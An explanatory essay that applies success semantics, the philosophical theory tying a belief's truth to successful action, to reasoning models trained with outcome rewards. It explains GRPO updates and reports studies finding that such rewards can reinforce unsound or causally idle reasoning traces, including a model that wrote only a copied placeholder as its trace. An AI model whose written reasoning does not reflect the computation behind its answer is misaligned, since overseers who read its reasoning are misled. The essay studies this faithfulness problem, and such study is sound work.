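# Reasoning Text or Hidden Activations: Which Carries the Belief That Success Tests?

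## What does it mean for success to test a belief?

Many current language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, write out reasoning before they answer a question. Suppose a developer asks such a model how many zeros stand at the end of the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes that each zero needs a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and that there are fewer factors of 5. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those are multiples of 25, which each add a second 5, so it answers 24. A program finds that the answer matches a key and issues a reward, and training adjusts the model to make similar output more likely. It is natural to say that the model believed something true about the multiples of 25 and that this belief helped it succeed. The belief might be the sentence about those multiples in the written reasoning, the numbers the network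 computed while producing that sentence, both, or neither.

Success semantics is a philosophical theory that says a belief's truth condition, the way the world has to be for the belief to be true, is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Philosophers developed the theory mostly with people and animals in mind. Whether we can use it to decide between reasoning text and hidden activations depends on what exactly the theory requires, and on some old objections to it.

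A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens it writes before its final answer make up its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. The model processes each token through a series of stages called layers, and its activations are the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token position. People can't read activations directly, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact or answer from the activations alone. A trace is faithful to the extent that, read as ordinary language, it describes the computation that produced the answer. An outcome reward, like the one in the example, is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model that wrote nonsense about the multiples of 25 and then answered 24 would get the same reward.

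### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

Success semantics goes back to a few lines in Frank Ramsey's opening paper for the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey wanted to know how the "mental factors" in a belief, such as words or images in someone's mind, relate to its "objective factors", the things the belief concerns. He considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. One can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous and mean only that it leaves them alone. The mental factors are then parts of the chicken's behaviour, and they are connected with poison because leaving the caterpillars alone is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and useless if they are not. More generally, he suggested that any actions that are useful if and only if p holds might count as a belief that p, and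 that this belief is true if p holds.

Ramsey then put the chicken aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He took the mental factors of these beliefs to be the words, spoken or imagined, together with a feeling of belief. Whether his account of the chicken also applies to verbal beliefs matters here because a reasoning trace consists of words. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reads him as ruling out that extension. Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, question that reading, and the 1927 text supports them. Ramsey wrote only that verbal beliefs were the better subject for logical criticism. He went on to say that the importance of all beliefs lies in their causes and especially their effects. He closed by defining the meaning of a sentence through the actions that asserting it would lead to, adding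 that he felt certain of this, "but of nothing more definite."

In 1990, J. T. Whyte proposed a more definite principle, which Nanay quotes. On this principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action that the belief and desire would together cause fulfils that desire.

The words "any desire" are important because the same belief can combine with different desires. *Tempered Pragmatism* (Rumfitt, 2016) examines at length an example from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. A woman believes that a certain pub is open. She wants a cider, so she walks there, and whether she gets one depends on whether the pub is open. The same belief would send her there if she wanted a beer, and might keep her at home if she wanted to avoid the noise. What she gets differs from case to case, so the results of her actions cannot be what the belief means. The belief's truth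 condition is what stays the same in every case, namely that the pub is open.

In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) explain that Ramsey's principle covers the actions a belief would cause as well as those it has caused, so a false belief does not become true because it happens to bring good results on one occasion. They take the principle to explain how a belief comes to have one truth condition rather than another, not to define truth. The principle applies only to full beliefs. Someone who thinks rain as likely as not may stay home from a picnic, but her half-belief does not guarantee how staying home will turn out. Dokic and Engel answer that a degree of belief must be a degree of belief in something, and that this content comes from the actions the state would cause if it were a full belief.

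### Desires and what reinforces them

Whyte's principle explains the truth of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so it needs an account of what fulfils a desire. If that account depends on beliefs, the theory is circular. To avoid this, Whyte proposed in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991) that we can tell what satisfies certain "basic" desires from what happens afterwards. The idea will be familiar to anyone who knows reward training.

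*Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006) formulates the idea as follows. An outcome G satisfies a desire D if D causes an action that brings about G, G makes D go away, and D's going away makes D more likely to cause the same action in future. For example, a man who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, gets some, stops wanting it, and is more likely to go to the fridge the next time he wants chocolate. Making the desire go away is not enough, because sour milk can also end an appetite without making anyone more likely to drink it again.

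Once the basic desires have contents, Whyte plans to use his principle to give truth conditions to the beliefs that combine with them, and then to use those beliefs to give contents to the remaining desires. One of these is the desire to be cremated, which cannot be reinforced because the person who had it is dead by the time it is fulfilled. Chandler objects that Whyte cannot yet apply the principle to beliefs, because it covers any desire with which a belief might combine. Applying it requires knowing the contents of all those desires, and at that stage only a few are known.

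Whyte saw another difficulty. A woman who wants real cherries and eats good imitations may well stop wanting cherries and go back to the same stall, although she never got what she wanted. He therefore restricted the account to normal conditions, in which the outcome would keep extinguishing the desire and reinforcing the action however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi replied that one cannot say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the agent wants. The same problem can arise in training, where a misprint in the answer key reinforces a wrong answer as firmly as if it were right. The parallel is also incomplete because reinforcement on Whyte's account starts from the agent's own desire, while an outcome reward comes from a program outside the model. Whether the model wants anything is a separate question.

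### Success now and success in the past

Reinforcement takes time, and some philosophers hold that content itself depends on the past. According to Dokic and Engel, David Papineau holds that beliefs have the biological function of leading to success when they are true. He distinguishes this primary purpose from secondary ones. For example, the belief that one will come through a fight unhurt may serve to make people fight well even when it is false, but this secondary purpose is not part of what the belief means. Ruth Millikan starts from the part of an organism that uses, or "consumes", a representation. The representation's content depends on the conditions in which that part, or its ancestors' version of it, did the job for which natural selection favoured it. These need not be the conditions the organism is usually in.

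For Dokic and Engel, history does not determine a belief's content. The facts on which an action's success depends are, in their phrase, "coeval with the action". Whether the drinker's trip to the pub succeeds depends on whether the pub is open tonight, not on how the drinker's ancestors came by their capacity for belief. Evolution may explain why an organism has beliefs and desires at all, but present success conditions determine their content.

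Historical views of belief and views based on present success differ when the world changes after learning ends. If Ramsey's chicken is moved to a farm where the same caterpillars are harmless but live on a plant that stings, avoiding them protects it from the stings, but it avoids them because of the earlier poison. On a historical view, the chicken has a false belief about poison, but on a view based on present success, its state has arguably come to concern the stings. A trained model is in a similar position whenever it is given problems unlike those in its training.

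### One action, many beliefs

Every action depends on several beliefs. The woman on her way to the pub believes that it is open, but also that it sells cider and is around the corner. If either of these other beliefs is false, she may go thirsty even though the pub is open. It is therefore unclear how the success of her walk can reveal the truth condition of any one belief. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, says that "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" may misdirect the action. Ramsey had already conceded that no particular action follows from one belief alone, in an unfinished manuscript from 1927 to 1929 that Rumfitt quotes.

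The standard reply treats actions like simultaneous equations. In Nanay's example, action A1 rests on beliefs B1, B2 and B3, A2 on B1, B4 and B5, and A3 on B1, B6 and B7. Each action's success depends on the truth of all three of its beliefs. Only B1 is shared by all three actions, so its truth condition is what their success conditions have in common. Mellor separates the pub beliefs in this way. If the woman wanted beer, the belief that the pub is open would lead her to go there, but the belief that it has cider would not.

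Even González de Prado Salas (2018), a severe critic of the theory, is willing to grant this reply in *Still Unsuccessful*. But the reply limits the theory, because a belief gets its own content only through its part in a range of actions. If a state served only one action, there would be nothing to compare.

### Obstacles that nobody thought of

An action can fail even when everything the agent believes is true. Suppose she reaches for a glass of water and it does not move, because somebody has glued it to the table. She had no belief about whether it was stuck, since the question never crossed her mind. Robert Brandom objects, in words that Dokic and Engel quote, that "ignorance is no less a threat than error". John Perry adds the case of gravity. On the moon, the same movement of the hand might send the water into the drinker's face. If every failure must come from a false belief, then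 every successful sip on earth requires a true belief about gravity.

Whyte answered that an agent also has a "no-impediment" belief, which is the belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this belief is either absent or uninformative. If it is a belief the agent must have to be moved to act, then nobody needs one, because an agent can act as long as she does not believe there is an obstacle, and people often try things that they think have only a chance of working. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then the principle is true by definition. González de Prado Salas thinks Nanay is too quick to call the principle empty, since we can still learn something by comparing several actions that share a belief.

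Rumfitt raises a similar dilemma for Mellor's version. Mellor holds that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for getting a cider "in its circumstances". If these are just the circumstances in which she gets a cider exactly when the pub is open, the claim is vacuous. If they are the circumstances in which the belief and the desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, for her walk to the pub, the claim has content but is, Rumfitt argues, false. Such circumstances are peculiar because they exclude, for instance, any wish for exercise that might have taken her to the pub anyway.

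Dokic and Engel defend the principle without weakening it, using an analogy with perception. A woman who sees through the window that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working properly, even though she has never considered the question and did not need to settle it first. In the same way, Dokic and Engel argue, a woman who lifts a glass is in a position to know that it was not glued down. They call this knowledge implicit, meaning that she has not formed the belief but her experience of acting would justify it if she did. The beliefs that guarantee success are therefore available to her without her having to keep an endless list of them in mind.

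González de Prado Salas points out that this works only when the agent manages to lift the glass. Brandom's case was one of failure, which the principle needs a false belief to explain. Nobody can conclude from a failed attempt to lift the glass that it was free. The criticism seems right. Dokic and Engel have an interesting account of what an agent can learn from success, but it doesn't answer the objection.

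Nanay gives up both the guarantee and the attempt to cover all beliefs. He restricts the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately precede and guide bodily action, such as the one that sets the direction and grip of a hand reaching for an apple. Nanay argues that these are not beliefs, and cites a demonstration with distorting goggles. People wearing goggles that shift everything to the left first throw a basketball wide of the basket, then hit it after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw, because something that guides the throw has changed even though their beliefs about where the basket is have not.

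A correct representation of this kind does not guarantee success, since the apple may explode at a touch. It makes success more probable:

P(success | representation correct) > P(success | representation incorrect)

Nanay requires that a correct representation make an action more likely to succeed whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. True beliefs do not meet this requirement. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard, for example, helps only if the agent also has suitable other beliefs. A correct representation of an apple assists several actions, including reaching and grasping, so Nanay picks the most inclusive action for which the requirement is met, here grasping. Nanay then identifies the representation's correctness condition with the condition that makes that action more likely to succeed.

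The narrower theory leaves out a good deal. A woman who slaps Cary Grant has the same pragmatic representation as one who slaps Archibald Leach, the same man under another name. Nanay accepts this and says that who the man is belongs to her beliefs, but their content then needs another explanation. Foxall and Pinheiro ask how an experimenter could establish the content of pragmatic representations, which are wordless. They argue that the evidence would have to come from what people report, which brings beliefs back in. González de Prado Salas holds that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version as well. The formula itself is also worrying, because the fact that the apple isn't glued to the table raises the probability of grasping it, whatever the agent has in mind, yet is hardly part of what her guiding state represents.

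González de Prado Salas's general argument is the most damaging one, because he grants the defenders nearly everything. He supposes that agents can somehow represent the absence of every possible obstacle, and asks whether one could then extract the truth condition of a single belief, such as the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta in the water will fail if the pasta is rotten, so the theorist has to separate the pasta's condition from the content of the belief. Considering a second action, calibrating a thermometer to 100°C, achieves this because rotten pasta doesn't hinder it. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, and so would someone knocking over the pot. Each further action eliminates some obstacles but may share others, and an agent is disposed to perform only so many actions on the strength of a belief. Young children and animals are disposed to perform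 few. The theorist could add actions that the agent is not disposed to perform, but then the content would depend on which ones the theorist chose.

Blackburn tries to avoid these problems by requiring only that truth explain success when success is no accident. González de Prado Salas replies that the state of the atmosphere and the insect's path both help explain why a bird catches an insect, and that which one we mention depends on what we want explained. He does not claim to have refuted Blackburn decisively. He also allows for instrumental beliefs, such as the belief that I can drink from this glass, which are true, almost by definition, when the action would succeed.

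Success semantics is in serious difficulty as a complete definition of what an ordinary belief means. The boiling-water argument shows that success conditions don't single out one content, but they can still exclude some. Comparing the pasta with the thermometer, for example, rules out the suggestion that the belief was about pasta. Success can therefore constrain what a state means, and the constraint gets tighter as the system uses that state in more ways.

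### What a belief means and what has the meaning

These disputes concern the content of a belief. A separate question is which thing has that content, and that thing is usually called the bearer. In the example of the zeros, one content is that four of the numbers up to 100 are multiples of 25. Its bearer might be the sentence in the trace, a pattern of activations, or the model as a whole. Several bearers can share a content, just as a diary note and a memory can both record that the pub is open.

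Ramsey gave more than one answer about bearers. He named parts of its behaviour for the chicken, and the words and the accompanying feeling for people who think in words. Rumfitt recounts that, by the later manuscript, Ramsey took the primary bearers of truth to be states of belief, each belonging to a particular thinker at a particular time.

Whyte's principle assigns a truth condition to something that already counts as a belief, but it does not list what could be one. It does require that a belief combine with a desire to cause the action. A sentence on the page that makes no difference to the answer does not meet this requirement, even if it is true. A pattern of activations does not meet it merely because a probe can predict the answer from the pattern, since a pattern can accompany an answer without helping to produce it. Even a sentence or pattern that does help produce the answer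 may not have the content one would expect. A sentence in a trace could contribute to a correct answer, yet its success could depend on a condition other than the one it states in English.

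## How does a reward for the final answer reach the text and the activations?

An outcome reward is a single number for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long. The way training spreads that number over the response determines whether success could have shaped the sentences in a trace, the activations behind them, or both. The usual setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares answers with a key or runs code against tests.

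### One update, step by step

Much RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It compares several responses to the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about the zeros at the end of the product of the numbers from 1 to 100 four times. At each step the network computes activations from the question and everything written so far, and its last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the four responses can differ:

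| Response | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counts 20 multiples of 5 and 4 multiples of 25, then adds them | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Counts 25 multiples of 4, then takes one away for 100 itself | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Counts 20 multiples of 5 and overlooks the multiples of 25 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Makes the same counts as A, then adds them wrongly | 25 | 0 | −1 |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO then turns each reward R into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

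advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token in a response gets the same advantage. The nonsense about multiples of 4 in response B therefore gets +1, and the correct count of the multiples of 25 in response D gets −1.

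Finally, training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns text into activations and activations into probabilities. In its plain form the change is proportional to

(1/G) Σᵢ advantageᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

where G is the number of responses, q is the question, yᵢ is the i-th response and π is the probability the model gives it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the advantage multiplies every token's term. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in their context, and tokens with a negative one less likely.

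This is a crude way to assign credit, but comparing responses refines it. Suppose that A and D are word for word the same until the addition. Up to that point they contain the same tokens in the same contexts, so the +1 and the −1 cancel exactly. The remaining update pushes the model towards "24" and away from "25" at the point where D went wrong. Nothing in the group offsets the push towards B's reasoning, because that would require responses in which the same reasoning led to a wrong answer, and on this question it leads to 24 whenever the model follows it to the end.

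### Selection for the text, gradients for the activations

The reward reaches tokens and activations by different routes. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can change the word "four" slightly and calculate the effect on the reward. Training therefore has to let the model write different traces and compare their rewards. It can only select among the traces the model happens to write, even if a better one exists.

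Activations vary smoothly with the weights, so calculus applies to them directly. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the probability of a token the model wrote and works back through the layers, computing how a small change in each activation, and then in each weight, would have altered that probability. The last layer gives each possible token a score, which the network converts into a probability. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the token's advantage is +1. The gradient on that token's score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the gradients on all the other scores add up to −0.8. Backpropagation then uses these gradients to compute the gradients on the activations that produced the scores.

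The gradients specify how to change the network's weights to make the tokens it wrote more or less likely. They contain no separate information about whether a token was true or helpful. The reward determines which text becomes more likely, and backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce that text.

When the network computes an answer, it uses activations at earlier positions, including those where it processed the trace. The gradient from the answer tokens ("24") therefore also flows back through those positions. It can change what the activations there encode even if the words of the trace stay the same.

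The lasting change from training is in the weights. Training doesn't reuse a trace after updating on it, and the network computes new activations for each text. In Whyte's account of desire, reinforcement leaves a greater tendency to act in a certain way. Similarly, RLVR leaves a tendency to write certain sentences and compute certain activations. If a sentence or a pattern of activations carries a belief, training reinforces it only by making the model more likely to produce others like it.

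### When the reward puts no pressure on the trace

The reward can favour one trace over another only if the model's chance of answering correctly depends on which trace it writes. We can derive this exactly for the plain policy gradient, which is the update above without GRPO's refinements, averaged over all the responses the model might give.

Let π(c) be the probability that the model writes trace c, and let V(c) be the chance that it answers correctly after writing c. Its expected reward J is

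J = Σ π(c) V(c)

with the sum running over all possible traces. A change in the weights can raise J by changing which traces the model writes or by changing how well it answers after a given trace. The product rule separates the two effects:

∇J = Σ ∇π(c) V(c) + Σ π(c) ∇V(c)

We can call the first sum the trace term and the second the answer term. If V(c) has the same value v for every trace, v factors out of the trace term, leaving v × ∇Σ π(c). The probabilities of all the traces add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the expected pressure on the traces is zero in this case.

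Suppose the model can write only two traces, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The trace term is then ∇p × (V₁ − V₂). If the first trace leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the difference is 0.6 and training favours the first. If both lead to a correct answer 60% of the time, the difference is zero and the term favours neither. When the two traces are equally likely, the model's overall accuracy is 60% in both cases, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the reward is shaping the text.

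The pressure also depends on how often the model already writes each trace. If a single adjustable score controls the choice between the two, ∇p equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the traces are equally likely and about 0.01 when the model writes the better one once in a hundred attempts. A good trace that rare gets about 1/25 as much pressure as an equally good one that the model writes half the time.

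V(c) measures how much a trace helps this model answer correctly, not whether the trace is true. Training will favour a false sentence that raises the chance of a correct answer over a true one that does not. But a difference in V shows that the text affects the answer, because once the weights and the question are fixed, responses differ before the answer only in their tokens and the activations those tokens determine. The trace as a whole therefore has the causal role that Whyte's principle requires of a belief. It is still hard to tell which sentence deserves the credit, just as it is hard to tell which belief does when many lie behind one action.

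The answer term remains even when V is the same for every trace. If the model is right 60% of the time whatever it writes, training can still raise that figure towards 100% by changing the activations that produce the answer. A model can therefore improve under an outcome reward without any pressure on its reasoning text. But training cannot change which text a model tends to write without changing the computation that writes it.

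### What happens in actual training runs

The derivation concerns averages, but training uses only a handful of samples at a time. Suppose both kinds of trace lead to a correct answer 60% of the time, and a group contains two responses of each kind. The chance that both kinds get the same number of answers right is 0.16² + 0.48² + 0.36², or about 39%. In the other 61% of groups, the update favours one kind of trace by chance. These chance effects average out to zero over many groups, but a run is finite and the text can drift before they do.

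*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 when half are correct. One lucky guess on a hard question can therefore strongly reinforce its whole trace. But the division does not create pressure where there was none, because if every trace has the same chance of success, the rewards are independent of the traces and remain so after rescaling.

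GRPO usually makes several small updates on the same batch of responses, and it uses clipping to limit how far they go. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 1.2 times its original value. When a trace makes no difference to the answer, the updates that raise and lower its tokens' probabilities cancel on average, which gives the zero result. Clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, clipping discards the updates that would raise it further but keeps those that lower it, so the probability tends to fall back.

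GRPO also penalizes the model for departing from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty applies to the trace whether or not the trace helps. A model that keeps writing readable English during training may therefore do so because of this penalty rather than because the English helps it reach the answer.

Some rewards depend on more than the answer. *NOVER* (2025) describes the common practice of adding a format reward when the model puts its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, which acts directly on the form of the trace. *NOVER*'s own method needs no checking program. It scores each trace by how probable the trace makes a reference answer, which comes close to measuring V(c) without sampling an answer. But it then rewards the traces in a group by rank, so a tiny difference in score can change the reward as much as a large one.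 There may therefore be pressure on the text even when the choice of trace hardly changes the probability of the reference answer.

A grader that could read the reasoning would have a stronger effect, because it could reward reasoning that looks good whether or not it helped the answer. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, advise hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. However, graders did have access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses.

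The most important complication is that the same weights produce the trace and the answer. After a small update of size η, the probability of a trace c changes by about η × ∇π(c) · ∇J, where the dot measures how far the two directions agree. Even if the trace term is zero and ∇J consists entirely of the answer term, this product is zero only when the direction that improves answers is perpendicular to the direction that changes the trace, and there is no reason to expect that. Training that raises the probability of the answer 24 may also make the model more likely to write "24" earlier in its reasoning, although writing it earlier earned no reward. On a historical view of content such as Millikan's, this change gives the text no new function, because training never selected the text for its effects.

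### Do outcome rewards favour sound reasoning?

Response B shows that an outcome reward can reinforce a bad argument. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it will nevertheless favour good arguments on average. They divide the possible traces for a question into correct ones, whose steps are accurate and lead to the answer, and incorrect ones. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, α the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the chance after an incorrect one. The mean reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. Writing σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages in a large group are

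correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect traces: −p(α − β) / σ

The calculation is the same as in the case of two traces, but α and β are now the average values of V for correct and incorrect traces. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.5, then σ is about 0.49, and the expected advantages are +0.61 for correct traces and −0.61 for incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with every update.

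The argument needs α to be greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this assumption the "Logic Prior" and think that models come to satisfy it in pre-training, when they learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. It is plausible for many mathematical problems, since a trace usually ends with the number that the answer repeats, and sound steps are more likely to arrive at the right number. It is less likely to hold when a model has a mistaken idea that happens to give right answers. Wen and colleagues accept that training would then reinforce the mistake. They suspect that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. Shared weights or drift could also produce these symptoms.

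Even when the assumption holds, the averages can hide a good deal. Suppose a model has three ways of tackling a question:

- It writes a sound argument 10% of the time and is then right 90% of the time.
- It takes an unsound shortcut 70% of the time and is then right 80% of the time.
- It writes a muddle 20% of the time and is then right 10% of the time.

Incorrect traces lead to a right answer about 64% of the time, so α is greater than β. But the shortcut earns more than the mean reward of 0.67, so training reinforces it too.

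The sound argument may even become less likely at first. In the simplest model, each trace has its own score, and the plain gradient changes that score by the trace's probability times its lead over the mean. The sound argument's score rises by 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023 and the shortcut's by 0.7 × 0.13 = 0.091, while the muddle's falls by 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.114. The average change, weighted by each trace's probability, is a rise of 0.043. The sound argument's score rises by less than that, so its probability falls. A positive average advantage for correct traces therefore doesn't guarantee that they become more common with every update, although the theorem claims it does.

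Wen and colleagues also measured what happens to reasoning in practice. The standard measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Earlier work had found that models before RLVR catch up with their trained versions on this measure when K is large, which suggested that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues object that a model with enough attempts can guess the right answer. Many of their problems come from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right number within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In one of their examples, a problem about rhombuses on a hyperbola, the model before RLVR wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, and still reached the correct answer, 480.

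Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the trace and the answer are correct. If D of G sampled responses meet this condition, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the G − D others) / (ways to choose K of all G)

Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. In the group of four above, two answers are correct, but only response A also has a sound trace. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

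Wen and colleagues used a small DeepSeek model to check each trace three times, and they reviewed many of the verdicts by hand. They compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 math problems with a variant of GRPO. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model had the higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

The advantage was smaller on two other sets of mathematical problems, which the untrained model could already solve given enough attempts, and it was absent on a set with many physics questions. There was also no clear gap at large K for another model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose starting point had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had reported better reasoning "for all values of K" without naming these exceptions.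 The results support the narrower conclusion that RLVR can make sound traces more common on hard problems when the model starts with few of them.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question, the judge accepted only about 70% of the traces that had led to a correct answer. The derivation above predicts that flawed traces can persist. Once the model answers correctly after sound and unsound traces alike, V is close to 1 for all of them, and the pressure toward sound traces nearly disappears. In GRPO it disappears completely when every response in a group is right, because every reward then equals the mean. Some of the apparent flaws may be the judge's mistakes, but Wen and colleagues doubt that a reward for answers alone can remove the rest.

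To test whether the traces were useful to another model, Wen and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the trained model's traces, and the copy became nearly as accurate as that model. Training on traces from later in the run generally helped the copy more than training on earlier ones, even when the judge had found errors in the traces. The text evidently contains something that helps a model reach correct answers and that the judge's standard of soundness does not fully capture. That standard also differs from faithfulness, because a judge can confirm that the counts of multiples of 5 and 25 add up to 24 without knowing whether the model reached 24 by counting them.

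## Does training on outcomes make the model rely on its reasoning text?

An outcome reward puts pressure on a reasoning trace only where the trace affects the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 tasks to find out how often the trace affects the answer, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. On nearly half of the tasks, the answer depended less on the trace after training than before.

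### Two measures of a trace

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), relies on forced answering, which means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model answering the question about the zeros gives 24 a probability of 0.1 for the first half of its trace and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.53 bits, so CIR is about 0.27. If 24 has a probability of 0.9 from the first token, CIR is 0.

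CIR also depends on where in the trace the important sentence comes. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and then only checks it, CIR is only about 0.05, even if the answer depended entirely on that first tenth. So when a trace is long and repetitive, a low CIR is weaker evidence that the answer didn't depend on it.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 even if it skips steps or never influenced the model's answer. If the model had settled on 24 before writing a clear explanation, SR could be 1 and CIR 0.

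### Results on the 40 tasks

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights that could follow instructions but had not yet gone through RLVR. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. Yu and colleagues trained the model on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples. CIR fell on 19 tasks, and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low values rarely improved.

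On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained models on the same tasks to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure had ended high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is more convincing than CIR alone because it doesn't depend on where in a trace the important step comes. On the first group of tasks, writing a trace brought no advantage, so the reward did little to favour one trace over another.

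The second group shows that outcome rewards can also make a model rely on its text. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose when Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because a small model can't solve these problems internally, so it can improve a great deal only by writing useful intermediate steps. Across the 40 tasks, however, gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in CIR.

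The results also depend on the starting model. Most tasks ended with low SR and CIR when the model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. SR generally rose with the 7-billion-parameter version, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

### Giving the model better traces to start from

Training puts little pressure on good traces that a model rarely writes, and Yu and colleagues tested whether this explained the worst results. They took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write out careful solutions. Before RLVR, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in a few of these solutions, leaving out the final answers. The approximate values after RLVR were:

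| Solutions imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures kept rising during RLVR itself, so the same outcome reward that had earlier let the traces deteriorate now strengthened the model's reliance on them, because the model now wrote some traces worth selecting.

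### Rewards aimed at the trace

A developer without expert solutions can add CIR or SR to the reward. When Yu and colleagues did this, rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so they also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

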